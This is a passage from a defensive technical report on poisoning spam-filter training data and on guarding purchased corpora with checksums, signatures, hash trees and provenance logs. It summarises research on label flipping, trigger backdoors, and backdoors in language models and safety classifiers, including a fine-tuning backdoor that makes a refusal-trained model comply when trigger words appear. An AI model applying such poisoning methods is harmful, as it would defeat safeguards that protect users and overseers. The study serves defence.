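The attack is easy to spot by checking message size, because each attack message is about as long as a novel. When the Usenet messages made up 2% of the messages in the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail.

**The focused attack.** Here the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 ham messages at random as targets, each tested on a fresh training set of 5,000 messages, half spam. They simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability, and then added 300 attack messages containing the guessed words. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6%.)

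When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target message, the filter's verdict changed to unsure or spam for 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and used only 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only twenty targets.

Guessing 30% of the words is often enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly. They fall because the attack messages make the spam collection larger without containing those words. At the example firm, suppose a bidder's name appears in 40 ham messages and no spam, which gives it a score of 0.01. Planting 300 spam messages that contain the name, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, raises its score to 0.88.

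The attacker in the 2008 tests could not write headers or set ham labels. The headers in the focused attack came from randomly chosen spam, so the target's real sender and mail server still counted as evidence of ham. An intruder at the supplier could remove that protection by copying the target's real headers into the planted spam. Nelson and colleagues expected ham-labelled attack messages to be more powerful, because they could put spam in the inbox.

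Even the weaker attacker is realistic. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes filters that treat all mail from blacklisted sources as spam and train on it automatically. A blacklisted sender can then write mail that skews the filter without having to fool a human labeller. The paper attributes the success of such attacks mainly to the simplicity of naive Bayes filters, which keep a single set of word frequencies for all spam, so the attacker's messages are mixed in with real spam. SpamBayes also pools its spam counts this way.

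### Flips spread across the whole corpus

Flipping labels is much less effective when the attacker wants to damage the filter on all mail at once. The best test on email comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They used 4,137 training messages from a spam set based on the Enron mail, and a linear support vector machine. This kind of model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and calls the message spam if the sum s is above zero. Training looks for weights that keep the following loss small across all the messages:

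`loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)`

Here y is +1 for a spam label and −1 for a ham label. A spam message with s = 2 has a loss of 0. Flipping its label raises the loss to 3, and training shifts the weights to reduce it. But correctly labelled messages that use the same words pull the weights back, so scattered flips have little effect.

Koh and colleagues gave the flipping attack several advantages. The attacker knew the test messages in advance, could add copies of them to the training set with flipped labels, and chose the copies that would mislead the model most. The only defence discarded the 5% of each class that lay furthest from the class average. At a poisoning rate of 3%, roughly 124 messages, the error rate rose by about 2 percentage points from about 3%. The researchers also planted messages with word counts optimised to evade several detectors, and these raised the error rate by 15 to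 20 points. They concluded that an attacker who controls only the labels has little power compared with one who also controls the text.

That conclusion concerns average error. At the example firm, the campaign accounts for 606 of 100,000 messages. If future mail has the same mix and the poisoned filter delivers the whole campaign, overall error rises by about 0.6 percentage points. The spammer would have succeeded completely, but the attack would look weak in an experiment that measures only average error. Koh and colleagues similarly argue that an indiscriminate attack has to change the model substantially, while a targeted one only has to change a few predictions and needs less control over the training data.

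Other types of model are more fragile. A decision tree classifies a message through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a certain word makes up more than 1% of the text. Training chooses each question by how well it separates spam from ham. The usual measure is the reduction in entropy, which for a group of messages with a share p of spam is

`entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)`

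An evenly mixed group has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one label has an entropy of 0. A question's information gain is the reduction in entropy from asking it. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives a toy example in which a question has an information gain of 0.16. Flipping one label changes the gain to 0.05 or 0.44, depending on which label the attacker flips. Lower in the tree, where the training program chooses each question using few messages, one flip can easily change which question it picks.

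Nobody can test every combination of flips, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose just 10 messages out of 1,000. The attack instead tries each possible flip in turn, keeps the one that lowers accuracy most, and repeats. It saves time by retraining only the branch that a flip affects. On Spambase, a public set of emails already converted to numerical features, flipping up to 10% of the labels lowered the model's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.70. F1 combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam that the model flags. The search took about three hours. A faster version took 15 minutes and lowered the score to 0.75.

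Two defences recovered part of the loss. Relabelling each message to match its nearest neighbours raised the score to 0.78, and training many trees on small separate samples raised it to 0.86.

These results depend on an attacker who knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Two methods that other researchers had designed for attacking spam filters without that knowledge did less damage. An intruder who has only the supplier's file is somewhere in between, because they know 40% of the example firm's corpus and may be able to guess which filter the firm uses. They would also have to flip 10,000 labels to reach 10% of the corpus, which is a quarter of the labels the supplier sent.

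*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compared several kinds of model on a task other than spam. The random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, was very accurate on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%. A support vector machine and a neural network were less affected. Together with the two email experiments, this suggests that scattered flips harm tree-based filters more than linear ones, although the three papers used different data and attackers.

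### Triggers

A trigger, such as a planted quotation, lets the attacker keep the filter working normally until they want to use it. Roychoudhury and Veldanda planted a quotation in the training data of a neural network that reads a message as a sequence of words. They trained it on 70% of the cleaned SpamAssassin mail, about 3,550 messages, of which about 730 are spam. They altered and relabelled a tenth of that spam, about 73 messages, for a poisoning rate of roughly 2%. They ran the experiment with two quotations, a joke about a crashed computer and a line attributed to Blaise Pascal, and trained the network five times with each.

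| | Joke: clean filter | Joke: poisoned filter | Pascal: clean filter | Pascal: poisoned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Spam with the quotation that passes as ham | 12.1% | 100% | 24.5% | 99.4% |

The poisoned filter that had learned the Pascal line caught about one of the roughly 157 test spam messages that contained it. Accuracy on ordinary mail did not drop, so an owner who checked only that would have had no reason to suspect anything.

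Even the clean filters missed between 12% and 25% of spam with a quotation at the end, compared with about 6% of ordinary spam. Harmless text at the end of a message gives spam a small advantage without any poisoning, and poisoning made such spam nearly certain to get through.

About 660 ordinary spam messages in the training set kept their spam label, while the 73 poisoned ones had similar text but a ham label. The network learns the quotation as a trigger because it was the only consistent difference between the two groups, and the network could fit both by classifying spam that contained it as ham.

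SpamBayes is harder to attack in this way because it combines tokens one by one. Suppose an attacker plants ten ham messages that each contain the same ten invented words. Each word then scores 0.5 / 11, or about 0.05. A spam message with ten tokens at 0.99 and all ten invented words scores about 0.51, which SpamBayes labels unsure. The attacker would need more than 40 invented words to bring the message down to ham, and planting more copies would barely reduce that number. That many words could fit in a long message but would be more conspicuous than a one-line quotation.

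A trigger can work without false labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) studied attacks in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. One set of tests used a writing style as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. On film reviews, the trigger nearly always worked at a rate of 1% to 2%. On hate-speech data, it never worked at 0.5% and worked about 60% of the time at 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed around 90% throughout.

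For a spam filter, the equivalent would be real ham, correctly labelled, in a style that the spammer plans to copy later. An attacker could contribute such mail without controlling the labels, and a reviewer who checked each label would find nothing wrong. The wide range of results also means a poisoning rate that works against one corpus may fail against another.

Language-model filters have had less testing. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* reports that fine-tuned models are susceptible to data poisoning. But its researchers simulated poisoning by training a model on one mail collection and testing it on another, without tampering with either, so the experiment measures how poorly a filter handles unfamiliar mail. The models also read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so an attacker would have to put a trigger in the opening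 lines, because a quotation at the end of a longer message would never reach such a filter.

### Does the number of poisoned messages matter, or their share?

Several recent experiments suggest that a buyer can't dilute a trigger attack on a language model by adding clean data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by their rate, the share of training data that is poisoned, which suggests that dilution would work.

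*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), is the main study. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all.

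The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's output was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly broken text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

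Another experiment in the same paper is closer to how a firm would build a filter. The researchers fine-tuned an already trained model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples in which the model complied if certain words followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The result was the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public interface.

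Their models generate text, while a spam filter chooses between two labels. The closest evidence for filters comes from *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that screen text for harmful content. The same small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a trigger in one of these classifiers, whatever the size of the training set. Spam filtering is a similar task, so a fine-tuned spam filter probably behaves the same way.

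The figure of 250 does not carry over as easily. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter language model that acts as an agent and calls software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the model never learned the trigger from fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000. About 73 messages were enough for Roychoudhury and Veldanda's much smaller network, and they did not look for the minimum. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough for certain simple models. The number needed seems to depend on the model, the training method and how complicated the hidden behaviour is. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

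Further training can also weaken a trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean text only, a trigger that made it switch from English to German slowly lost its effect. They did not test whether triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Similar weakening would help a firm that keeps updating one model with clean mail, but a firm that retrains from scratch on the same corpus would reintroduce the trigger each time.

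In SpamBayes, the score of an invented word depends on the number of planted messages that contain it, not on their share of the corpus, because no clean message uses the word. Ten planted ham messages give it a score of 0.05 whether the corpus contains 10,000 messages or ten million. The effect of a trigger in a neural network may also depend on the number of planted messages, since clean text rarely contains the trigger.

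A dictionary attack needs more messages to poison a larger corpus, because it has to outweigh more real evidence. In the calculation above, 101 attack messages raised the score of "invoice" from 0.10 to 0.67 in a corpus of 10,000. In a corpus of 100,000 with the same mix, "invoice" would appear in 500 ham and 50 spam messages, and the same attack would raise its score only to 0.23. Flipping a campaign's labels works similarly, because each correctly labelled message from the campaign counts against the flipped ones.

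More clean mail therefore helps the example firm against planted vocabulary and flipped campaigns, but probably not against a trigger. If 250 messages were enough to plant a trigger, they would make up 0.25% of the firm's corpus and about 0.6% of what the supplier sent.

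## Verifying the download with checksums and signatures

A few hundred altered messages can change a filter's verdict on a campaign, and nobody at the example firm is likely to notice them by reading through 40,000. It is much easier to find out whether the file that arrived is the one the supplier released. The firm needs a checksum and a digital signature from the supplier, and it follows the same six steps for each delivery:

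1. Obtain the expected checksum by a separate route, such as an email from the contract manager, and not from the server that holds the corpus.
2. Compute the checksum of the downloaded file. On Linux, `sha256sum corpus.tar.gz` does this.
3. Compare the two values in full. If they differ, set the file aside and ask the supplier why.
4. Verify the signature against a public key that the firm fixed in advance, ideally when it signed the contract.
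5. Check the version number and date against the last delivery the firm accepted.
6. Store the file read-only under its checksum, and recompute the checksum before every training run.

The firm should unpack the archive and run its import script only after step 5, because until then it does not know who wrote the file.

### What a matching checksum shows

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one label in the supplier's file changes about half of those bits unpredictably. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files to find a different one with the same value. If the hash of the firm's copy matches the expected value, the copy is therefore identical to the file that produced that value.

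A matching checksum doesn't rule out tampering, because the attacker may have computed it. Many publishers put the checksum on the same server as the file, where an intruder who replaces the corpus can replace the checksum too. The malicious agent-framework packages of November 2026 came out under the toolkit's official name, so a checksum published alongside them would have matched. If the firm gets the checksum through its contract manager instead, an attacker has to compromise a second system.

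The hash function also matters. Researchers have built pairs of different files that share a checksum under MD5 or SHA-1, two older hash functions. An insider at the supplier could prepare such a pair, show an auditor the clean corpus and ship the poisoned one.

Published checksums help only if the download program checks the files against them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two face-image datasets that came with hashes. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and for one dataset the user had to run a separate program to do it.

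### What the checksum has to cover

A checksum detects changes only in the data it was computed from. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images, released a version with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that the hashes covered only the text of each web address and caption. Anyone who controlled an address could still have swapped the image without changing the hash.

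Labels are the part of a spam corpus that checksums most easily miss. According to the readme of SpamAssassin's public corpus, each message's file name contains a message number and the message's MD5 checksum. Moving a message between the spam and non-spam folders changes its label but not its checksum. Someone who edits the text can rename the file to match the new checksum.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposed a way to cover every message and label with one value. He had trained a model to recognise vehicles from sound recordings and then changed 48 labels, 0.5% of the total, from truck to car. The model took 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. His remedy is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For mail, the supplier would start by computing one hash per message, called a leaf:

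`leaf = SHA-256(message ID ‖ label ‖ SHA-256(message))`

The sign ‖ means the program joins the values end to end. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. For 40,000 messages this takes 16 rounds. Flipping a label changes its leaf and every value above it up to the root, so the supplier needs to sign only the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed one.

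A single checksum for the whole archive would also detect a changed label, provided the archive contained the labels. A hash tree is more useful when the check fails, because the firm can compare the leaves it computed with the supplier's list and see which messages are affected.

### What a signature adds

If the supplier signs its deliveries, the firm needs a trustworthy channel to it only once, to obtain the supplier's public key, whereas checksums alone require one for every delivery.

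To sign a file, the supplier's program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. SpamAssassin signed its rule updates with an RSA key when an administrator logged the check in 2018. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. If h is the hash, the signature s is

`s = h^d mod n`

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone with the public key can then check that

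`s^e mod n = h`

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file whose hash is 4 has the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The buyer computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the buyer still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file. These numbers are far too small for real use, where n has 2,048 bits or more and the program pads the hash before signing.

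The owner derives d from the prime factors of n, here 3 and 11, so anyone who can factor n can sign as the supplier. Factoring n is impractical for ordinary computers at real key sizes, and the security of RSA depends on this remaining true.

GnuPG, a free signing program, reports a good signature if it matches any key in its collection. An intruder on the publishing host can generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered corpus and leave the public key next to it. A buyer who downloads the corpus and key from that host will see a valid signature. The example firm should get the key's fingerprint, a hash that identifies it, from the supplier in person or in the contract. It should record the whole fingerprint, because an eight-digit hexadecimal key ID has only about 4.3 billion possible values and an attacker can generate keys until one matches.

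A thief who has the supplier's private key can sign anything, and the firm's check will pass. The thief can also backdate the signature, because its date comes from the signer's own computer. The firm's log of when it received each file is better evidence, but the supplier also needs a way to tell its customers quickly that a key is no longer safe. Browser makers have such a system for website certificates. According to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, published in December 2026, it protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the certificate company eMudhra the month before. Few sellers of labelled mail are likely to have a comparable system.

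HTTPS encrypts a download and shows that the server controls the domain name in the address. It does not show that the file is the one the supplier made, or that the domain still belongs to the same people. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the expired domains they had bought, so a downloader that required HTTPS would have connected to those domains without a warning. HTTPS is still useful for fetching a checksum from the supplier's own site when the corpus comes from a mirror.

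### How SpamAssassin checks its rule updates

SpamAssassin distributes new filtering rules through mirrors that other people run, so its update program has to deal with most of these problems. According to the July 2026 manual for *sa-update*, the program checks signatures by default. If an administrator turns this off, it checks only a SHA-256 or SHA-512 checksum. The checksum can show that a download is corrupt, but according to the manual it "does not offer any form of security" as to whether the archive is legitimate.

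The program accepts signatures only from keys on its "release trusted" list, which by default contains the project's release key and its sub-key. An administrator who wants rules from another publisher has to import that publisher's key and then mark it as trusted with a separate option. If a mirror operator alters an archive and signs it with their own key, the archive will therefore fail the check, even if the administrator has imported that key.

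A valid signature does not allow an update to run code. By default, the program disables any line in the downloaded rules that would load a plugin, and the manual advises against changing this even for the project's own updates. The example firm could similarly accept signed mail from its supplier but reject loader scripts even if they are signed.

A log from April 2018 shows why the program needs the signature as well as the checksum. In *"SHA1 verification failed" for sa-update.bitwell.fi*, Larsen (2018) reported that several servers could not install updates from one mirror. On April 11, the archive's SHA-1 checksum did not match the published one. On April 13, another update's checksum matched, but GnuPG reported a bad signature. The program deleted its temporary files and stopped with an error, so the server kept its old rules.

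The cause turned out to be harmless. The project had two automatic jobs that built rules, and both could publish an archive under the same file name a few hours apart. The mirror cached files, so it could serve the archive and checksum from one build with the signature from the other. The checksum would then match, but the signature check would fail. A developer changed the build script to produce only one archive under each name, and a mirror administrator confirmed the fix.

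An intruder who had replaced the archive and its checksum but did not have the signing key would have produced the same log entries. Larsen could not have distinguished the two cases from the log alone, and got the answer by asking the people who built the file. When a delivery fails the check, the example firm should also ask the people who built the file, and it should keep the check on even if the last three failures were false alarms. Larsen's servers had more checksum failures in May, which the developers put down to a mirror that was out of service, and in July.

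In *Obtain variance to keep producing SHA-1 signatures for rules*, McGrail asked whether SpamAssassin could keep publishing SHA-1 values for old installations. Another SpamAssassin developer objected that these were checksums, which protect only against corruption, and that calling them signatures would confuse people. A supplier's salesperson may make the same mistake, so a firm that is promised a "SHA-256 signature" should ask whether it is made with a private key.

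### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after the supplier publishes a newer file. An attacker who controls a mirror can serve last year's corpus with last year's signature, and every check up to step 4 will pass if the firm also accepts the old checksum. This lets an attacker bring back poisoned data that the supplier has since found and removed. It also helps a spammer with a new campaign, because the old file contains none of that campaign's messages.

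The SpamAssassin update program looks up the current version number (1907730 in the manual's example for SpamAssassin 4.0.0) through DNS, separately from the mirror that supplies the file. If a mirror offers an older version number, the numbers will not match. But the signature covers only the archive's contents, not its file name, so a hostile mirror could rename an old archive with the current number. The manual mentions no check inside the archive that would catch this.

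The example firm can avoid the problem if its supplier signs a text file containing the corpus checksum, the version number, the date and the number of spam and ham messages. The firm then refuses any delivery whose version is not higher than the last one it accepted. It should also investigate when a monthly delivery is more than a few days late, because an attacker can keep a firm on old data by blocking the new file.

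SpamAssassin's public corpus shows how confusing versions can get even without an attacker. In late 2025, its download directory held nine archives, with no checksum or signature for any of them. The archive names contain dates, but a date doesn't identify a single version. For example, the hard ham archive dated February 28, 2003 was last modified on December 16, 2004, when the maintainer recorded a change to some hostnames in it. People who downloaded it before and after that day have different files with the same name.

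The directory also has 2003 and 2005 versions of one spam archive. The 2003 version presumably still contains the mislabelled ham that the maintainer removed in March 2005.

A firm that wants to use this corpus cannot complete steps 1 to 4. It can instead compute and record the archive's SHA-256 value at the first download, then compare it with a long-standing user's value for the same archive. Agreement would show that both have the same file, but not who made it. Copies elsewhere are of little use for this comparison. The third-party copy on Hugging Face is a table with one row per message, so its checksum could not match the original archive's.

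### After the check

Verification covers only the copy that was checked, as it was at the time of the check. A script that checks the download and then fetches the corpus again for training has not checked the data it uses. An intruder on the firm's own systems can also change the file after it has been checked.

Storing the corpus under its checksum deals with both problems. The file name is then the expected checksum, and the training job opens the file by that name, recomputes the checksum and stops if the two differ. A later delivery has a different checksum and a different name, so it cannot overwrite the old one. The firm also needs to keep a list of approved checksums on a separate system. Otherwise an intruder could alter the corpus, save it under its new checksum and point the training job to it.

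In its May 2025 guidance with partner agencies, the NSA recommends that the buyer add its own signature to a dataset when taking it in, and keep the data in a signed database that only allows additions. If the buyer changes an item, the new version goes in as a separate entry with a note of the change. The buyer should check the database's certificate each time it trains and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

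The example firm needs a checksum for the output of its import script, because the supplier's signature covers only the archive that the script converts. If the firm records checksums for the archive, the script and the output, it can later rerun the script on a clean machine and check whether the output matches.

### The cost of strict matching

A checksum detects that a file has changed, but not whether the change is malicious. Carlini and colleagues compared hashes for a set of 3.3 million captioned images, using the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. Discarding every mismatch would have removed 62% of the images still available, leaving a third of the original set.

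Few of the 1.8 million changes were likely to be attacks. Websites crop and resize pictures, save them in another format or replace them with sharper versions. Some dataset makers therefore use a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures the same value. According to Carlini and colleagues, this would not stop poisoning, because an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

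A mail corpus that contains its messages loses much less, because the supplier's archive should not change between signing and download. Most mismatches occur when a program rewrites line endings, adds a header or compresses the archive again, which changes the checksum even though nobody has edited a word. The firm can avoid this by asking for the supplier's original file and hashing it before any other program processes it. A looser comparison that ignored spacing and headers would keep some messages, but it would also let an attacker change the headers.

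### Which signature to ask for in December 2026

The May 2025 guidance recommends checksums for data in storage and in transit, and digital signatures on the original data and on each later revision, signed by the person who made it. The agencies ask for quantum-resistant signatures because a large enough quantum computer could factor the modulus of an RSA key and also solve the different problem behind elliptic-curve signatures, the other common kind. Dahme calls the risk "harvest-now, forge-later", in which an attacker collects signed files today and forges replacements once such a computer exists. The SHA-256 hashes in his tree would remain safe.

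The subject became more urgent on December 2, 2026, when the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. That day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected algorithms.

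Outside experts have tried to work out which ones they are. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA asked organisations to look for P-256 and Ed25519, two widely used kinds of elliptic-curve key, but not RSA. He concluded that elliptic curves of this size are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, was more cautious and pointed out that he is not a cryptographer. The NSA might have listed Ed25519 only because it was never on the agency's approved list.

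Garrett still thinks P-256 is probably affected. Experts normally rate it as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key, but Chrome is about to stop trusting certain high-level certificates with P-256 keys while still trusting those with 2,048-bit RSA keys. Garrett does not know how much an attack on P-256 would cost. Mozilla assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system.

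If the algorithm were broken, an attacker could forge the supplier's signature from the public key alone, which would have the same effect on the example firm as a stolen key. A state is unlikely to spend much on letting spam through, and stealing a login at the supplier is almost certainly cheaper at present. But attacks usually get cheaper, and a firm agreeing on a key with a new supplier has no reason to choose an elliptic curve of this size.

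The replacement standards come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They include ML-DSA, whose security rests on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions. On November 30, the AI company Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, including a quantum algorithm that solves some of them faster. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised NIST's statement for naming no algorithms and giving no technical detail. He also stresses that the published lattice results are separate from the undisclosed discoveries.

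Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that an independent panel of 21 cryptographers found the new lattice attack would need more computing resources against ML-DSA than attacks already known. The panel accepted that the attack might improve, and recommended combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics. NIST also plans to retire quantum-vulnerable algorithms sooner, but has not given dates. An executive order of June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on designated federal systems by the end of 2031, but it does not bind private buyers of spam data.

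Quantum-resistant signatures are larger than the ones they replace. The table uses the sizes in Cloudflare's July 2026 comparison, *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*.

| Algorithm | One signature | A signature on each of 40,000 messages | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 2.6 MB | On the NSA's list of algorithms to look for |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 256 bytes | 10.2 MB | A last resort for old systems; the NSA's stopgap is 3,072 bits |
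| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 96.8 MB | NIST standard, available now |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 314 MB | NIST standard that does not depend on lattices |

Signature size and signing speed hardly matter if the supplier signs one root or one checksum per delivery, even though SLH-DSA-128s takes about 14,000 times as long to sign as ML-DSA-44. The supplier could follow the panel's advice and sign each delivery with both algorithms. The two signatures would take up about 10 kilobytes in total, and the firm would require both to be valid.

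Software support for ML-DSA is uneven. SpamAssassin's update program works only with GnuPG. Valsorda recommends version 10.6 of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, which offers a key type that combines ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519. OpenSSH's key tool can also sign ordinary files, so a supplier could probably use such a key to sign its corpus. If neither the supplier nor the firm can handle ML-DSA yet, Valsorda's fallback is 3,072-bit RSA or the larger elliptic curve P-384. Mozilla signs Firefox updates mostly with P-384 and 4,096-bit RSA keys. It does not believe these are at immediate risk but plans to replace them.

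On a dataset host such as Hugging Face, a buyer can request a specific revision of a dataset by its identifier instead of taking the latest. Like a recorded checksum, this protects against a later replacement. It does not show who uploaded the revision, so the supplier's signature is still necessary.

The firm will probably have to replace its chosen algorithm one day. NIST (2025) calls the ability to do this without disrupting the systems that use the algorithm "crypto agility". SpamAssassin lacked this ability when the project decided to drop SHA-1. Versions of its update program older than 3.4.2 refused any update without a SHA-1 file, so old installations would get no more rules once the project stopped publishing those files in March 2020. The example firm's contract should therefore state how the supplier will announce a new key. The firm should confirm the new key's fingerprint by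 phone rather than rely on a message signed with the old key, since the supplier may be replacing that key because someone else can now sign with it.

### When the supplier signs a poisoned corpus

All six steps compare the firm's copy with the supplier's, so they miss any poisoning that happens before the supplier signs the corpus. If someone flips the labels of the campaign's 500 messages an hour before the supplier exports and signs it, the checksum matches, the signature is valid, the version is new, and the stored copy never changes. The filter still learns to treat the campaign's domain as a sign of ham.

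Carlini and colleagues state the same limit for the image hashes they proposed. They assume that the maintainer is honest and that no insider or intruder poisoned the list before its release. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised material. The buyer can then hold the supplier responsible, but a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if it has not discovered the poisoning.

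The supplier can reduce the risk by waiting before it signs. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested freezing a snapshot, holding it for a while, and applying only corrections from trusted moderators before release. They estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers undo from 50% to 90%. If the example firm's supplier held its midnight export for a day, its staff could review the false "not spam" reports from 11 p.m. before signing the export. Waiting would not help against changes that look correct to a reviewer, or against an intruder who can edit the export after the review.

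The signature and checksum also help if the supplier discovers the poisoning later. The supplier can publish the checksum of the bad release, and every customer who stored its deliveries by checksum can find out within minutes whether it trained on that file.

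## Tracing and comparing the sources

A valid signature shows that the example firm has the supplier's file, but not where the supplier got each message or who chose its label. If the supplier passes that information on, the firm can trace a suspicious label to the person or program that set it and check whether labels from one source agree with labels from another.

### What the supplier should record

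Provenance information helps others judge how far to trust a piece of data, as Moreau (2013) notes in *PROV-XML*, a draft web standard. For labelled mail, a useful record would look like this one, for a message from the spam campaign in the example firm's corpus:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collector | Supplier's reporting mailbox, server 3 |
| Time of receipt | November 12, 2026, 09:14 |
| Hash of the message as received | 64 hexadecimal digits |
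| First label | Spam, annotator 17, by reading, November 13, 10:40 |
| Current label | Ham, account 5512, "not spam" button, November 30, 23:04 |
| Later changes to the text | Export program removed one header, December 1, 00:02 |
| Corpus that the supplier copied it from | None |

The labelling method matters as much as the labeller, because a person who reads the message, a recipient who clicks a button, a blocklist and an older filter make different mistakes, and an attacker can influence each differently. The time of labelling needs its own field. In this example, the campaign's messages may have arrived over several weeks, but somebody changed all their labels within an hour. Account numbers can replace names if each labeller keeps the same number across deliveries.

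Few public corpora come with anything like this, and the Hugging Face copy of the SpamAssassin corpus does not even describe how its labels were chosen.

### Protecting the records

A supplier could alter the records after the fact, and so could an intruder. A log that only accepts additions makes this visible. The usual design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

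`h_n = SHA-256(h_(n−1) ‖ record_n)`

If someone changes record 12,000 of 40,000, its hash changes and so do the 28,000 that follow. The supplier signs the last hash in the chain. An intruder who has the signing key could recompute the whole chain and sign it again, so the firm should store the last hash from every delivery. When the next log arrives, the firm recomputes the chain up to the last record of the previous delivery and checks that the result matches the stored hash.

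The NSA recommends a signed, append-only database to help organisations trace modified data to its source and to ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". The NSA accepts that a firm may have to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only log. For mail, the firm can delete the message and keep its hash and record.

The log preserves whatever the supplier's system wrote at the time. An intruder who logs in as annotator 17 and flips labels creates valid entries in that annotator's name.

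### What to demand from a supplier

The joint guidance wants certification to start with whoever compiled the data. The compilers should certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Ideally they should also explain how they filter and show evidence that it works, such as test results. It warns too that an attacker can change the metadata, so buyers should check that it is complete and consistent before they train. The example firm's contract could ask for:

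- a log entry with the fields above for every message;
- the name and version of every corpus that the supplier copied mail from;
- the supplier's latest test of its own labellers, with the error rate for each labelling method;
- a signed statement that the delivery contains no known compromised material;
- notice within a few days if the supplier finds a compromised account, with a list of every label that the account set.

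The last item lets the firm remove one account's labels and keep the rest.

Standards bodies have been working on formats for such records. MLCommons released version 1.1 of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, on January 29, 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). According to its announcement (MLCommons, 2026), this version adds provenance that software can process and trace through a dataset's whole history. A committee at OASIS, another standards body, published a draft format on May 7 for recording the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data, and kept public review open until June 12 (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). Bobbit, who co-chairs that committee, traces the work to eight categories of metadata that an industry group, the Data and Trust Alliance, considered essential (*How Data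 Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). The German standards institute, DIN, also lists a July 2026 edition of the final draft of an international standard (*ISO/IEC FDIS 5181*, 2026). The firm could ask for a Croissant file describing the whole delivery and a separate log with one entry per message.

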